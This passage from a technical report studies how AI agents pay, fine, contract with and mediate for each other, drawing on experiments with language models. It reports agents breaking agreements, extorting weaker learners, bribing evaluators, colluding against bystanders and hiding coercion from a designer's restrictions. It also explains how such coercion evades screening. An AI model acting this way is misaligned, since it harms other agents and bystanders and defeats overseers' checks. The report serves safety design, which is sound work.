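The same principle defeats two schemes that exploit recipients separately. Dal Bó's vote buyer could pay so little because a voter who refused could not stop the others from accepting. If the buyer needs all three voters to sign a single contract, each refuses, because signing yields −2.9 and refusing yields 0. The buyer would then have to pay as much as under a unanimity rule. Segal's seller could no longer sign up two customers for almost nothing. Each would want more than 3 to give up the benefits of a rival, so the seller would have to pay more than 6 in total to keep the rival out, which earns it only 4.

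A giver would prefer to split such a contract into separate ones, so the channel must put all connected promises to one vote, in which a single refusal cancels them all.

#### Rollback after a contract has started

Rollback is simple before play starts, because the channel can just discard the promises. Once the agents have acted, the channel can return money but may not be able to restore their earlier situation. Consent would not have protected B in the earlier example, where its outside job disappeared and A cut its pay from 4.5 to 2.1. If the job had disappeared before a first contract ended, B would accept a second one at the lower rate, because it would otherwise get 0.

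Each vote protects an agent only relative to its position when it votes. The first contract could compensate B for the lost job if A does not renew the contract. A contract also needs terms for leaving early. If A can leave at any time, B has the same problem sooner. If B is paid several rounds in advance and then leaves, it can keep money it has not earned, so the channel should return the unearned part to A. The staged commitments of Geffner and colleagues limit these risks by letting any player stop after a small step, though promises already made stay binding.

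### Who gets the gain

The efficiency proof also shows how a proposer can take almost all the gain from an agreement. The proposer offers each of the others barely more than they would get by refusing, and a self-interested agent accepts. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row could combine the fines of 1.5 with a fixed payment of 0.9 from Column to Row. Both would cooperate, but Row would end with −0.1 and Column with −1.9. Column would sign because refusing would leave it with −2.

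In the cleaning example, leaving aside strikes and dumping, whoever proposes gets nearly the whole gain of 3 from cooperation. A would propose paying B just over 2, while B would ask for almost 5. Choosing the proposer at random would give each about 1.5 on average, though each contract would still be lopsided.

A thin margin is risky as well as unfair. If B agrees to clean for 2.1 but turns out to give up 2.2 by cleaning, B loses 0.1 every round despite having consented. At 3.5, B would still gain despite the same mistake. A designer could require each party's estimated gain to exceed the likely error in the estimate, or guarantee each party a minimum share of the total gain. Both rules would block some contracts that would have helped everyone a little.

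Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) study a principal (a party that hires the others) that repeatedly offers contracts to agents that differ in ways it cannot see. When trained to promote fairness, the principal learned to offer every agent the same linear contract, which equalized their outcomes in a social dilemma without reducing overall performance. A self-interested peer such as A would have no reason to learn to offer such a contract, so a designer who wants equal outcomes has to constrain the proposer or have another party propose the contracts.

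### When refusing is dangerous

The veto guarantees B only what it would get without a contract. Suppose A will strike B unless B cleans. B then gets −4 if it idles and −2 if it cleans, so its fallback is −2 instead of 0, and it will sign any contract that gives it more than −2.

A can use this to collect protection money. Suppose cleaning is worth only 1 to A. Without threats, A would not hire B, because B would want more than 2 to clean. Under the threat, B cleans without pay, which gives A 1 and B −2. A then proposes that B idle and pay A 1.9 a round in return for a binding promise not to strike.

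| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat, no contract | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, no contract | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Threat and contract | 1.9 | −1.9 | 0 |

B consents, the total rises by 1, and the contract is efficient as the theorem defines it. $D_B$ is +0.1 if the baseline includes the threat, but −1.9 if the baseline excludes A.

As with a costly fine, B may doubt the threat unless A can commit to it or expects to meet B again. If they keep meeting, A may strike early to build a reputation, because each round of protection money covers the cost of nearly two strikes.

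The channel can stop contracts from rewarding such threats by comparing each contract with what the recipient would get if the proposer were passive. It would then reject the protection contract. B would be slightly worse off in the short run, because it would have to go back to cleaning for −2. A could still strike, but it could get only 1 a round from its threat instead of 1.9.

Requiring the parties' consent also doesn't protect bystanders. A and B together gain more from dumping than from cleaning, so if only they vote, their efficient contract is to dump. If C is also a party, cleaning gives the best total. C's vote then serves the same purpose as the ban on payments for harm, but it also lets C demand a share of the gain from cleaning.

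### Contracts that language models negotiate

Language models can write their own contracts, so researchers can test whether agents consent to good terms without choosing the terms for them. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, each player proposed a contract, the players chose one by approval vote, and it took effect only if they all then accepted it. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates, average payoffs rose from 0.07 without any mechanism to 0.80 with contracts. In a simulation where higher-earning models gradually replaced the others, the average with contracts reached 0.999.

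Rejecting the contract and defecting was still an equilibrium if everyone did it, but the models usually avoided it. In 81 percent of cases in the prisoner's dilemma and 94 percent in the public-goods game, they proposed contracts that made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did.

The gains were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. Consent also gives little protection to an agent that misunderstands the contract. Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve Stag Hunt for the two weakest models, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, perhaps because contracts were too complicated for them.

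Wyse and colleagues studied a longer game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a 4-by-4 board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching color for each move. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal squares. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. A player that fails to reach it gets nothing. Six models, none of them among the leading models at the end of 2026, each played against a copy of itself on 80 boards.

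Without contracts, players could promise to pay for each other's moves but did not have to keep those promises. On average they broke 32 percent of them, with rates ranging from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a binding contract before they moved. In one version, a separate model turned the agreement into code that listed who would pay for which squares, and both players had to approve the code. In another, the conversation itself served as the contract, and the separate model decided at each move whether it applied. Coded contracts raised joint reward from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed two of the other's chips, the share of games in which both finished was:

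| No contract | Coded contract | Natural-language contract |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 79% | 46% |

Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few for players to finish without further trades. Players with natural-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further trades as the other players, often arguing that the contract already covered what they needed. It therefore seems worthwhile to show both parties the exact terms before they accept, although the two kinds of contract also differed in how the terms took effect.

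On half the boards, Red could finish alone but Blue needed help, which put Red in the stronger position. Coded contracts raised Blue's average reward by 68 percent and did not significantly change Red's. In 49 percent of cases, the two players agreed to pay for equal numbers of squares, so Red often failed to use its advantage.

The results were less equal when players negotiated over points instead of squares. On 39 percent of these boards (74 percent for the Qwen models), the contract gave points for finishing to only one player. When Red used take-it-or-leave-it tactics, it negotiated an average net gain of 7.4 points. The form of a contract can therefore affect how much of the gain the stronger party takes, even when both have the same right to refuse.

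Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested contracts that nobody enforced. Models playing a customer and a supplier agreed on a catering contract, then carried it out over several weeks of payments and production. Prices could change, and goods could spoil or get lost. The models negotiated mutually beneficial contracts when there was little uncertainty. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings of models did so, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. The models rarely added terms for what should happen if something went wrong unless prompted.

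The agents also broke their agreements, defecting against a cooperative partner in 16 to 90 percent of episodes, depending on the model and setting. Making the contracts easier to fulfill did not stop this. Telling the agents not to defect, or describing institutional incentives against it, cut the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but also significantly reduced their earnings. A designer should still measure $D_j$ after agents have consented, because they may have misjudged the contract or the other side may break it.

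## Using mediators and escrow

B can consent to a contract and still go unpaid. If B cleans first and A pays afterwards, A does best to keep its money, which leaves B with −2. A mediator, a third party that acts for agents or enforces payments between them, can prevent this. Mediators can do four different jobs, and each needs different powers:

- holding a payment until someone verifies that the recipient has met a stated condition, which is called escrow
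- screening proposed payment rules and blocking those that bribe or threaten
- choosing environment actions for agents that delegate their moves
- changing agents' incentives by promising them money from outside the game

### An escrow transaction

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft standard for escrow between AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. In the cleaning example, a transaction would run as follows.

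1. A creates a job with a deadline, names B as the worker and chooses an evaluator. A and B agree on a price of 2.5.
2. A deposits the 2.5. After this, nobody can change the price and A cannot withdraw the money.
3. B cleans the river and submits a record of the work.
4. The evaluator checks the river. If it approves, B gets the money, minus any fees. If it rejects the work, A gets a refund.
5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund to A.

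The standard has no procedure for disputes, so the evaluator's decision is final. A designer who wants appeals could hold the money for a few more rounds and let the losing side pay for a second evaluation.

Escrow stops A from refusing to pay for approved work or demanding extra work before it pays. It also stops B from raising its price halfway through. But it covers only jobs that A has already funded, so A can still cut its offer for the next job after B has given up other work.

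Escrow also depends on accurate reports. The standard allows A to be its own evaluator, in which case A can reject good work, take back the 2.5 and still benefit from the clean river. An evaluator that does nothing until the deadline has the same effect.

Honest mistakes matter too. Suppose the evaluator wrongly rejects B's cleaning with probability $e$ and wrongly approves idling with probability $f$. At a price $p$, B does better by cleaning than by idling if

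$$p(1-e) - 2 > pf, \quad \text{or} \quad p(1-e-f) > 2$$

The two error rates must add up to less than 20 percent at a price of 2.5, but can add up to almost 50 percent at a price of 4.

One contributor to the online discussion of *ERC-8183* proposed that workers also post a bond, which goes to the client if they fail. A bond of 2.5 would double what B loses by idling and getting caught, so the evaluator's errors could add up to almost 60 percent before B preferred to idle. But B would also lose the bond whenever the evaluator wrongly rejected its work. B would take the job only if that happened less than 10 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent without a bond.

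### Why a mediator has to screen payments

Escrow works just as well for a bribe. A can deposit 1.1 for dumping, and the evaluator can confirm that the waste has reached C's field. Many harmful acts can be checked afterwards in this way, and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) suggests that outside enforcement almost always requires a commitment that others can check.

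Without escrow, distrust blocks some bribes, but it can block payments for honest work more easily. Suppose B thinks that A will pay with probability $q$. A must then promise more than $2/q$ for cleaning or $1/q$ for dumping. Each act is worth 5 to A, so if A intends to keep its word, it gains from buying cleaning only if $q$ is above 0.4 and dumping only if $q$ is above 0.2. If $q$ is 0.3, A gains only from buying dumping. Escrow makes both deals possible, but A still prefers to buy dumping.

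Escrow can also make threats believable. A loses 1 by striking B, so once B has refused to clean, A would rather not strike. But suppose A deposits 2, which it gets back only if B cleans or A strikes B. If B refuses, A now loses 1 by striking and 2 by not striking, so it strikes. B foresees this and cleans. A gets its deposit back and gains 5 from the cleaning, and B gets −2.

This deposit gets around several of the earlier restrictions. It does not fine B, so a ban on negative incentives between agents does not cover it. It changes only A's reward, so a rule requiring consent from everyone whose reward changes would not give B a veto. The record of completed payments shows only a refund.

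A mediator that enforces payments has to screen them before it accepts any money. It should refuse payments for harming bystanders and any deposit that gives one agent a reason to harm another. Geffner and colleagues note that their protocol of small, staged promises can be seen as a mediator that collects and enforces promises. Such a mediator could screen each new promise and enforce the cap on its size.

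*ERC-8183* allows screening through an optional program called a hook, which can block a job before the client funds it. But the client chooses the hook, so A could choose one that permits dumping. In the reference code by Crapis and colleagues, an administrator approves the hooks that clients may use, but the code also allows jobs with no hook by default. A channel designed to prevent bribery would have to apply the same screen to every job.

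### Delegating moves to a mediator

A mediator can also produce cooperation without moving money. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) builds on a 2009 model by the game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz. In that model, each player either acts for itself or lets the mediator act for it, and the mediator's choice can depend on which other players have delegated.

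In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. With the payoffs that Yang and colleagues used, the game becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 | −3, 0 |
| **Row defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| **Row delegates** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |

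Delegating is never worse than defecting, and is better by 1 if the other player also delegates. So it is an equilibrium for both players to delegate, though it is still one for both to defect. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that for any symmetric game, there is a mediator that makes it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, with the highest total payoff possible in any mediated equilibrium.

Delegation alone does not help in the cleaning example, because A has no move that would repay B for cleaning. The mediator would also have to transfer money from A to B.

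#### Mediators that learn

Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator alongside the agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator that maximized the total reward of the agents that delegated to it was enough to produce cooperation. Both agents delegated about 96 percent of the time, and the mediator cooperated for them in 98 percent of those cases.

With more players, free riding becomes a problem. In a three-player public-goods game, each player has 1 unit to keep or contribute, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally. If all three contribute, each gains 1. If the mediator contributes for any two players who delegate, the third can stay out and gain 4/3, while the other two gain only 1/3 each.

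Ivanov and colleagues added two constraints to prevent this. An agent that delegates must do at least as well as it would by staying out, and an agent that stays out must do no better than it would by delegating. In this game, the best mediator that satisfies both constraints contributes with probability 0.75 when only two players delegate. The third player then expects a reward of 0.75 × 4/3 = 1 from staying out, the same as from delegating. The table shows average rewards in the trained groups, where 1 means that everyone contributes.

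| Players | No mediator | Mediator without constraints | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

Longer commitments also helped in a version with repeated moves. With three players and the constrained mediator, the average reward rose from 0.478 when agents could leave after every step to 0.986 when they had to delegate for ten steps at a time. But a longer commitment gives an agent fewer chances to leave a bad arrangement.

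These constraints do not rule out coercion, because they compare delegating with staying out while the mediator still acts for the others, not with having no mediator. In the cleaning example, suppose A delegates and the mediator strikes B unless B delegates too. If B delegates, the mediator has B do the cleaning. B gets −2 by delegating and −4 by staying out, so both constraints hold, and the total for the two agents rises from 0 to 3.

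The training method could even encourage the mediator to strike outsiders. To discourage free riding, it subtracts a weighted share of an outsider's reward from the mediator's objective. A strike on outsider B lowers A's reward by 1 and B's by 4, so the mediator gains by striking whenever that weight exceeds 1/4. Ivanov and colleagues did not test a game in which agents could attack each other. A designer could also require that no agent does worse than in the no-channel baseline.

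McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2021) propose a safer design in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*. Each agent states the action it would take alone and whether it wants to delegate. The mediator changes actions only if at least two agents delegate, and only if each delegating agent does at least as well as it would have with the original actions. They contrast this with a "punishing" mediator, which uses the agents that delegate to hurt those that do not. With this mediator, everyone does badly unless all the agents delegate at once.

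Their guarantee would stop the mediator from making B clean without pay, as long as B's original choice was not already a response to a threat. But it covers only agents that delegate. If the mediator could also transfer money, A and B could both delegate and gain from dumping while C bore the loss.

### Promising money from outside the game

An outside party can sometimes change what agents do without spending anything. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first appeared in 2003) studies a payer that cannot change the rules of a game or fine the players but can promise them money for particular outcomes.

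In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider, and sharing a provider halves its value to each.

| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 uses fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 uses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The payer wants the two agents to use different providers. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one. Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider whatever agent 2 does. It gets 13 instead of 4 if agent 2 uses the fast one, and 6 instead of 2 if agent 2 uses the slow one. Agent 2 does better with the slow provider, getting 4 instead of 3 if agent 1 uses the fast one, and 12 instead of 6 if agent 1 uses the slow one. So agent 1 uses the fast provider and gets 6, agent 2 uses the slow one and gets 4, and the payer owes nothing because they chose different providers.

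The payer needs money that it never expects to spend, because the agents must believe that it would keep its promises. The promises of 10 could be reduced to just over 1 for agent 1 and just over 4 for agent 2. Because the two promises cover different outcomes, a deposit of just over 4 would back both.

To make a chosen outcome $z$ the best choice for every player, whatever the others do, the payer must spend

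$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z)\big]$$

This adds up what each player could gain by departing from $z$ alone. The cost is zero exactly when $z$ is a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so inducing mutual cooperation costs 2. In the cleaning example, the payer would have to spend 2 to induce cleaning but only 1 to induce dumping.

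This makes the payer's motives important. In Chicken, the payer could choose which player goes straight, again without paying anything. A hostile payer could also push agents towards the worst equilibrium of a game. The channel therefore has to record and screen promises from outsiders as well as those between agents.

The method also requires the payer to observe what the agents do. When the payer would accept any of several outcomes, working out whether a given budget is enough to secure one of them is NP-hard. Monderer and Tennenholtz also show that private information can make it impossible to secure an outcome for free.

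### How well language models use mediators

Tewolde and colleagues compared mediators and contracts with repeated play and reputation in *CoopEval*. They used four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma
- a three-player public-goods game
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim between $2 and $5, and the lower claim sets the payment for both, with a $2 bonus for the lower claimant and a $2 penalty for the other

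Each model proposed a mediator whose actions depended on how many players delegated. As with contracts, the players voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. With repeated play, each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, and players could see the last three rounds. The six models played in every combination, three times each.

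The table gives average payoffs on the same scale as before (0 if everyone defects, 1 if everyone cooperates), first with an equal mix of models and then after 1,000 steps of simulated selection.

| | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partners' own records only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
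| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection therefore removed most of the difference between mediators and contracts. The weaker models caused much of that difference, because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate even to a good mediator. GPT-4o averaged 0.24 with mediators, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash averaged more than 0.85.

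The models usually proposed workable mediators. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 percent of the proposals made it an equilibrium for every player to delegate to the mediator. The rate was about 22 percent lower in the other two games. One good proposal was often enough, since the players could vote for it.

Every model earned more on average with mediators or contracts than with no mechanism, so there is no sign that either made any model worse off overall. But Tewolde and colleagues did not test for coercion. The players could not strike each other, and their agreements could not harm bystanders. The researchers warn that agents could use these mechanisms to collude against others.

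#### A market with dishonest traders

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested mediators in a setting closer to escrow. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could accept a trade, reject it, or take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. If both sides delegated a trade to the mediator, neither could cheat. The researchers added 16 dishonest traders in three stages over 200 rounds.

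Honest agents' total earnings averaged 1,556 with the mediator, 1,209 with communication alone and 1,130 with contracts. They did worst, at 685, when they could pay to punish each other. The mediator was free and took one step to use, while contracts required a proposal, a review and two signatures. Agents completed 8,330 trades with the mediator and 2,717 with contracts. They broke 21 percent of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty of 6.

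Contracts ranked below no mechanism at all, unlike in *CoopEval*, but Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. The same caution applies to their attacks on the mediated market. The most damaging attackers sent misleading messages about other traders' intentions and made offers they would not honor. Honest agents earned 13.3 percent less with these attackers than with simpler cheats. But a cruder set of attackers raised honest agents' earnings by 14 percent, so chance could explain changes of this size. None of the attackers tried bribery or extortion.

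Earnings were also less equal with the mediator than with a regulator that fined and suspended cheats. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same, was 0.221 with the mediator and 0.068 with the regulator.

### Payment systems for AI agents

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open standard for payments by agents that buy things for people. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user authorizes an agent through signed records called mandates, one covering what the agent may buy and another covering the payment.

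If the user will be absent, they first sign open mandates that set conditions. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs closed mandates for that exact transaction. The merchant and the payment companies must use deterministic code to check these mandates against the user's conditions, because a language model could make mistakes or attack the system.

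AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set, including a range for each payment, a total budget, permitted payees and conditions for repeat payments. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a similar tool, then in private preview, which gives a seller limited access to a buyer's payment method without revealing the card number. Stripe says that the agent's request specifies the seller and the amount, and that the access expires.

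If limits apply only to each payee, an agent can spend more by adding payees. Dakota, a payments company, requires an overall ceiling whenever a user adds a payee to an agent's mandate. It also counts scheduled payments against the agent's budget before they go out. A peer-incentive channel could count promised payments in the same way, so that an agent could not promise the same money to several others.

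These systems give less help after something goes wrong. AP2 requires signed receipts, which can show what the user authorized and what each company saw, but it leaves others to resolve disputes. Stripe's *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce* presents returns and refunds as separate steps that a seller's system has to handle. *ERC-8183* makes refunds automatic, but only because it treats the evaluator's decision as final.

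The limits also mainly protect the payer. They help show that A's owner authorized a payment to B, but not whether B earned it by harming C. A payment of 1.25 for dumping can pass every check if A's owner approves it. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits, which could include a test for harm, but the user would still decide whether to apply it, so a channel operator would have to impose the test on everyone to protect C.

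### When the mediator is the problem

A mediator's own incentives also matter, whether it is an agent or a program. In the reference code for *ERC-8183*, the evaluator can earn a fee only if it approves the work, which gives it a reason to approve bad work. Paying the same fee for approval or rejection would remove this bias.

Fees can also be used for extortion. The same code lets an administrator change the fees at any time, and it applies the rate in force when the evaluator approves the work. Because the platform's and evaluator's fees can together reach 100 percent, an administrator could wait until B had cleaned the river and then take the whole payment. The channel should fix all fees when A makes its deposit. Even without abuse, fees reduce what agents can gain. A 20 percent fee on a payment of 2.5 would leave B with exactly what cleaning costs it.

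Agents can also bribe the mediator, much as free riders paid leaders for leniency. A false rejection would get A a refund of 2.5, so A would pay up to that much for one. Contributors to the discussion of *ERC-8183* suggested requiring evaluators to put up a stake they lose if they cheat. If the system catches a false rejection a quarter of the time, the stake must exceed 10 to deter a bribe of 2.5. An evaluator handling ten such jobs at once could accept ten bribes and lose its stake only once, so the stake has to grow with the total value of those jobs.

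The contributors also proposed choosing evaluators at random, so that A could not pick a friendly one. A could still approach the chosen evaluator, unless the evaluator's identity stays secret until it has made its decision.

With a single mediator, one failure can also stop every payment. AP2 divides the work among five roles, but it allows one company to fill all of them. A majority vote among several evaluators would be more reliable. If three evaluators are each wrong 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time.

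However, three evaluators also form a committee of the kind that Dal Bó studied, so A could buy a rejection for almost nothing by promising to pay well only for decisive votes. The channel should therefore not enforce any payment from A or B to an evaluator except a fixed fee.

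## Checking whether coercion moves to other actions

The restrictions so far apply to payments, fines and promises, but A can also strike B, which lowers A's reward by 1 and B's by 4. Suppose the designer bans fines, and A adopts the rule of striking B in any round when B does not clean. B cleans and gets −2, just as it did under the threat of a fine, so the ban has not helped B. Because B obeys, A never strikes, and the designer sees a clean river, no fines and no strikes.

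Channel substitution is the shift of coercion from a restricted channel to environment actions or to another channel. It can also hurt bystanders. Suppose the designer bans payments for dumping, and A starts striking B whenever B idles. A earns 5 from either kind of work, so it leaves the choice to B, and B dumps because it loses 1 less by dumping than by cleaning. A no longer pays for the dumping, and the bystander C still loses 6.

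### When a threat works

A threat works if the recipient expects to lose more by refusing than by complying. If the punishment costs the recipient $h$, complying costs it $c$, and the giver carries out the threat with probability $q$, the condition is

$$qh > c$$

If a strike lowers B's reward by 4 and cleaning lowers it by 2, A has to follow through on its threat more than half the time. If the strike lowered B's reward by 40, A would need to follow through only slightly more than 5 percent of the time.

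As with a costly fine, B may doubt the threat unless A has committed itself to it or expects to meet B again. If one strike makes B clean in every later round, and A discounts each round by $\gamma$, the strike pays for itself when

$$\frac{5\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 1$$

which holds for any $\gamma$ above 1/6.

Habit also makes learning agents' threats credible. A trained policy that strikes after a refusal will do so even in the last round, when striking no longer brings any benefit. Training may not remove the habit, because B rarely refuses and A therefore rarely loses reward by striking.

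### Extortion without a payment channel

Disabling strikes would not rule out this kind of pressure, because an agent can punish another simply by withholding cooperation. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how far one player can take this. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. A player who defects alone gets 5, and the other gets 0. In one of their examples, player X looks only at the previous round and cooperates with these probabilities:

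| Previous round | Probability that X cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 1/2 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever Y does, the players' long-run average scores then satisfy

$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1)$$

X therefore gains three times as much as Y over mutual defection. Press and Dyson call this multiple the extortion factor.

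The reason is that X cannot become more cooperative, or less, forever. Over a long game, the changes in its probability of cooperating from one round to the next must average zero. After the four outcomes in the table, those changes are −2/13, −1/2, +7/26 and 0. X has chosen them so that each one equals

$$\tfrac{1}{26}\big[(\text{X's payoff} - 1) - 3\,(\text{Y's payoff} - 1)\big]$$

For example, when X cooperates and Y defects, the bracket is −1 − 12 = −13, which gives −1/2. Since the changes average zero, the bracket does too, which gives the equation above. Press and Dyson call these strategies zero-determinant because their proof makes a determinant equal zero.

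Y does best by always cooperating. X then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and averages 3.73, while Y averages 1.91. If Y always defects, both get 1. Y gains nothing by remembering more of the game than X does. Press and Dyson also simulated a Y that improved its score in small steps against an X with an extortion factor of 5. In every run, Y ended up always cooperating and scored 1.59 to X's 3.94.

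Whether this is a threat depends on the baseline. Compared with mutual defection, Y loses nothing by refusing and gains 0.91 by complying, so X is making a lopsided offer. But X is making a threat if the baseline is mutual cooperation, which would give Y 3.

X can also fix Y's score. If X cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the same four outcomes, Y averages exactly 2 whatever it does. Other probabilities fix Y's score anywhere from 1 to 3. Press and Dyson point out that X could change this level according to any feature of Y's recent play, and so train Y to do what X wants. X can thus reward and punish Y through ordinary moves in a repeated game, with much the same effect as payments and fines.

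### Agents that learn to extort

Press and Dyson derived their strategies algebraically, but learning agents can find similar ones. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents to maximize their reward over many episodes while their partners were still learning. These agents are called learning-aware because they can observe how their behavior changes what their partners learn. A naive learner treats the other agent as a fixed part of the world. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, learning-aware agents learned to extort naive ones, even when they started out always defecting.

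Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, got a stronger effect with two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. One copy updated its weights after each 20-round episode. The other copy, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and saw a running count of past outcomes.

| Average reward per round | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
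| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned more than any zero-determinant extortion strategy could. It cooperated less as training went on, but the change was slow enough that its opponent kept cooperating. The opponent could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so the shaper was exploiting a slow learner, much as the giver did in the asymmetric Escape Room. A test that scripts the opponent to refuse would find no threat, but comparing the opponent's reward with the 1.00 it gets against an ordinary learner shows a loss of 0.90.

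Freezing an agent's weights does not protect it from extortion if it can still adapt within an episode. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent against randomly chosen fixed strategies until it could learn its best response to an opponent within a 100-round game. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its adaptation. Language models adapt to what they read in a similar way, so they may have the same weakness, though Weis and colleagues tested much smaller networks.

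### When both sides extort

Two fixed extorters do badly against each other. If each insists on gaining three times as much as the other over mutual defection, both gains must be zero, so each player gets only the mutual-defection payoff of 1. Extorters that keep learning can do better. When Meulemans and colleagues paired two learning-aware agents that had learned to extort naive ones, both became cooperative. Each agent's strategy made cooperation more rewarding for the other. Weis and colleagues found the same when they trained two of their extorters together.

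Whether the agents cooperated depended on whom they trained with. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents came to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Extorting naive agents was rewarding, so the learning-aware agents learned to do it instead of always defecting. Meeting other extorters then pushed them towards cooperation. Weis and colleagues' agents cooperated when they spent half their games against random fixed strategies. They fell back to mutual defection without those opponents, or when they were told at the start which opponent they faced.

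A designer who sees extortion early in training therefore need not stop it at once, since it may be a step towards cooperation. But the result gives little reason to expect cooperation in the cleaning example. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can withhold something the other wants, whereas B can hurt A only by refusing to clean, and A's strikes make refusing too harmful to B. Even between evenly matched agents, cooperation followed a period in which the naive learners lost out to extortion. A designer should check that strong agents still cooperate with weaker ones, because the agents that cooperated with each other in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments went on extorting naive learners.

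An unequal division of work does not show whether coercion has moved to other actions. Meulemans and colleagues also used a two-player version of Cleanup in which agents could zap each other, temporarily freezing the target. Naive agents did more of the cleaning when their partner was learning-aware. They also zapped less and earned more on average than with partners trained by other methods.

### A substitution index

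To find out how much coercion a restriction has merely moved, a designer can compare the harm that appears in environment actions with the harm that disappears from the channel:

$$\text{substitution index} = \frac{E_1 - E_0}{C_0 - C_1}$$

Here $E$ is the harm done through environment actions and $C$ is the harm done through the channel, without the restriction (0) and with it (1). Both should include harm to bystanders and losses from giving in to threats. These losses count toward $E$ if the threatened punishment is an environment action, and toward $C$ if it would come through the channel.

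In the cleaning example, the threat of a fine harms B by 2 before the ban. After the ban, the threat of a strike also harms B by 2, so the index is 2/2 = 1, which means all the harm has moved. An index of 0 would mean that none had. The index can also exceed 1. When A replaces its bribe for dumping with a threat, the ban removes a harm of 6 to C from the channel, but the threat harms C by 6 and B by 1, so the index is 7/6.

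If A would both fine and strike B for refusing, the designer cannot tell which punishment made B obey. Training the agents under four sets of rules avoids this problem. B's losses would be:

| | Strikes possible | Strikes disabled |
|---|---|---|
| **Fines allowed** | 2 | 2 |
| **Fines banned** | 2 | 0 |

The ban saves B 2 when A's strikes are disabled, but nothing when A can strike. The index is the share of that saving lost when A can strike, which here is all of it.

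The index becomes unreliable when the channel caused little harm to begin with, because the denominator is then close to zero. A designer should report the numerator and denominator as well as the ratio. The remaining harm also matters, since an index of 0.2 could still leave B with a large loss.

### Testing for threats that nobody carries out

Since a successful threat leaves no strikes to count, the designer has to make the recipient refuse.

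1. Train separate groups of agents with and without the restriction, for long enough that givers can discover other ways to apply pressure.
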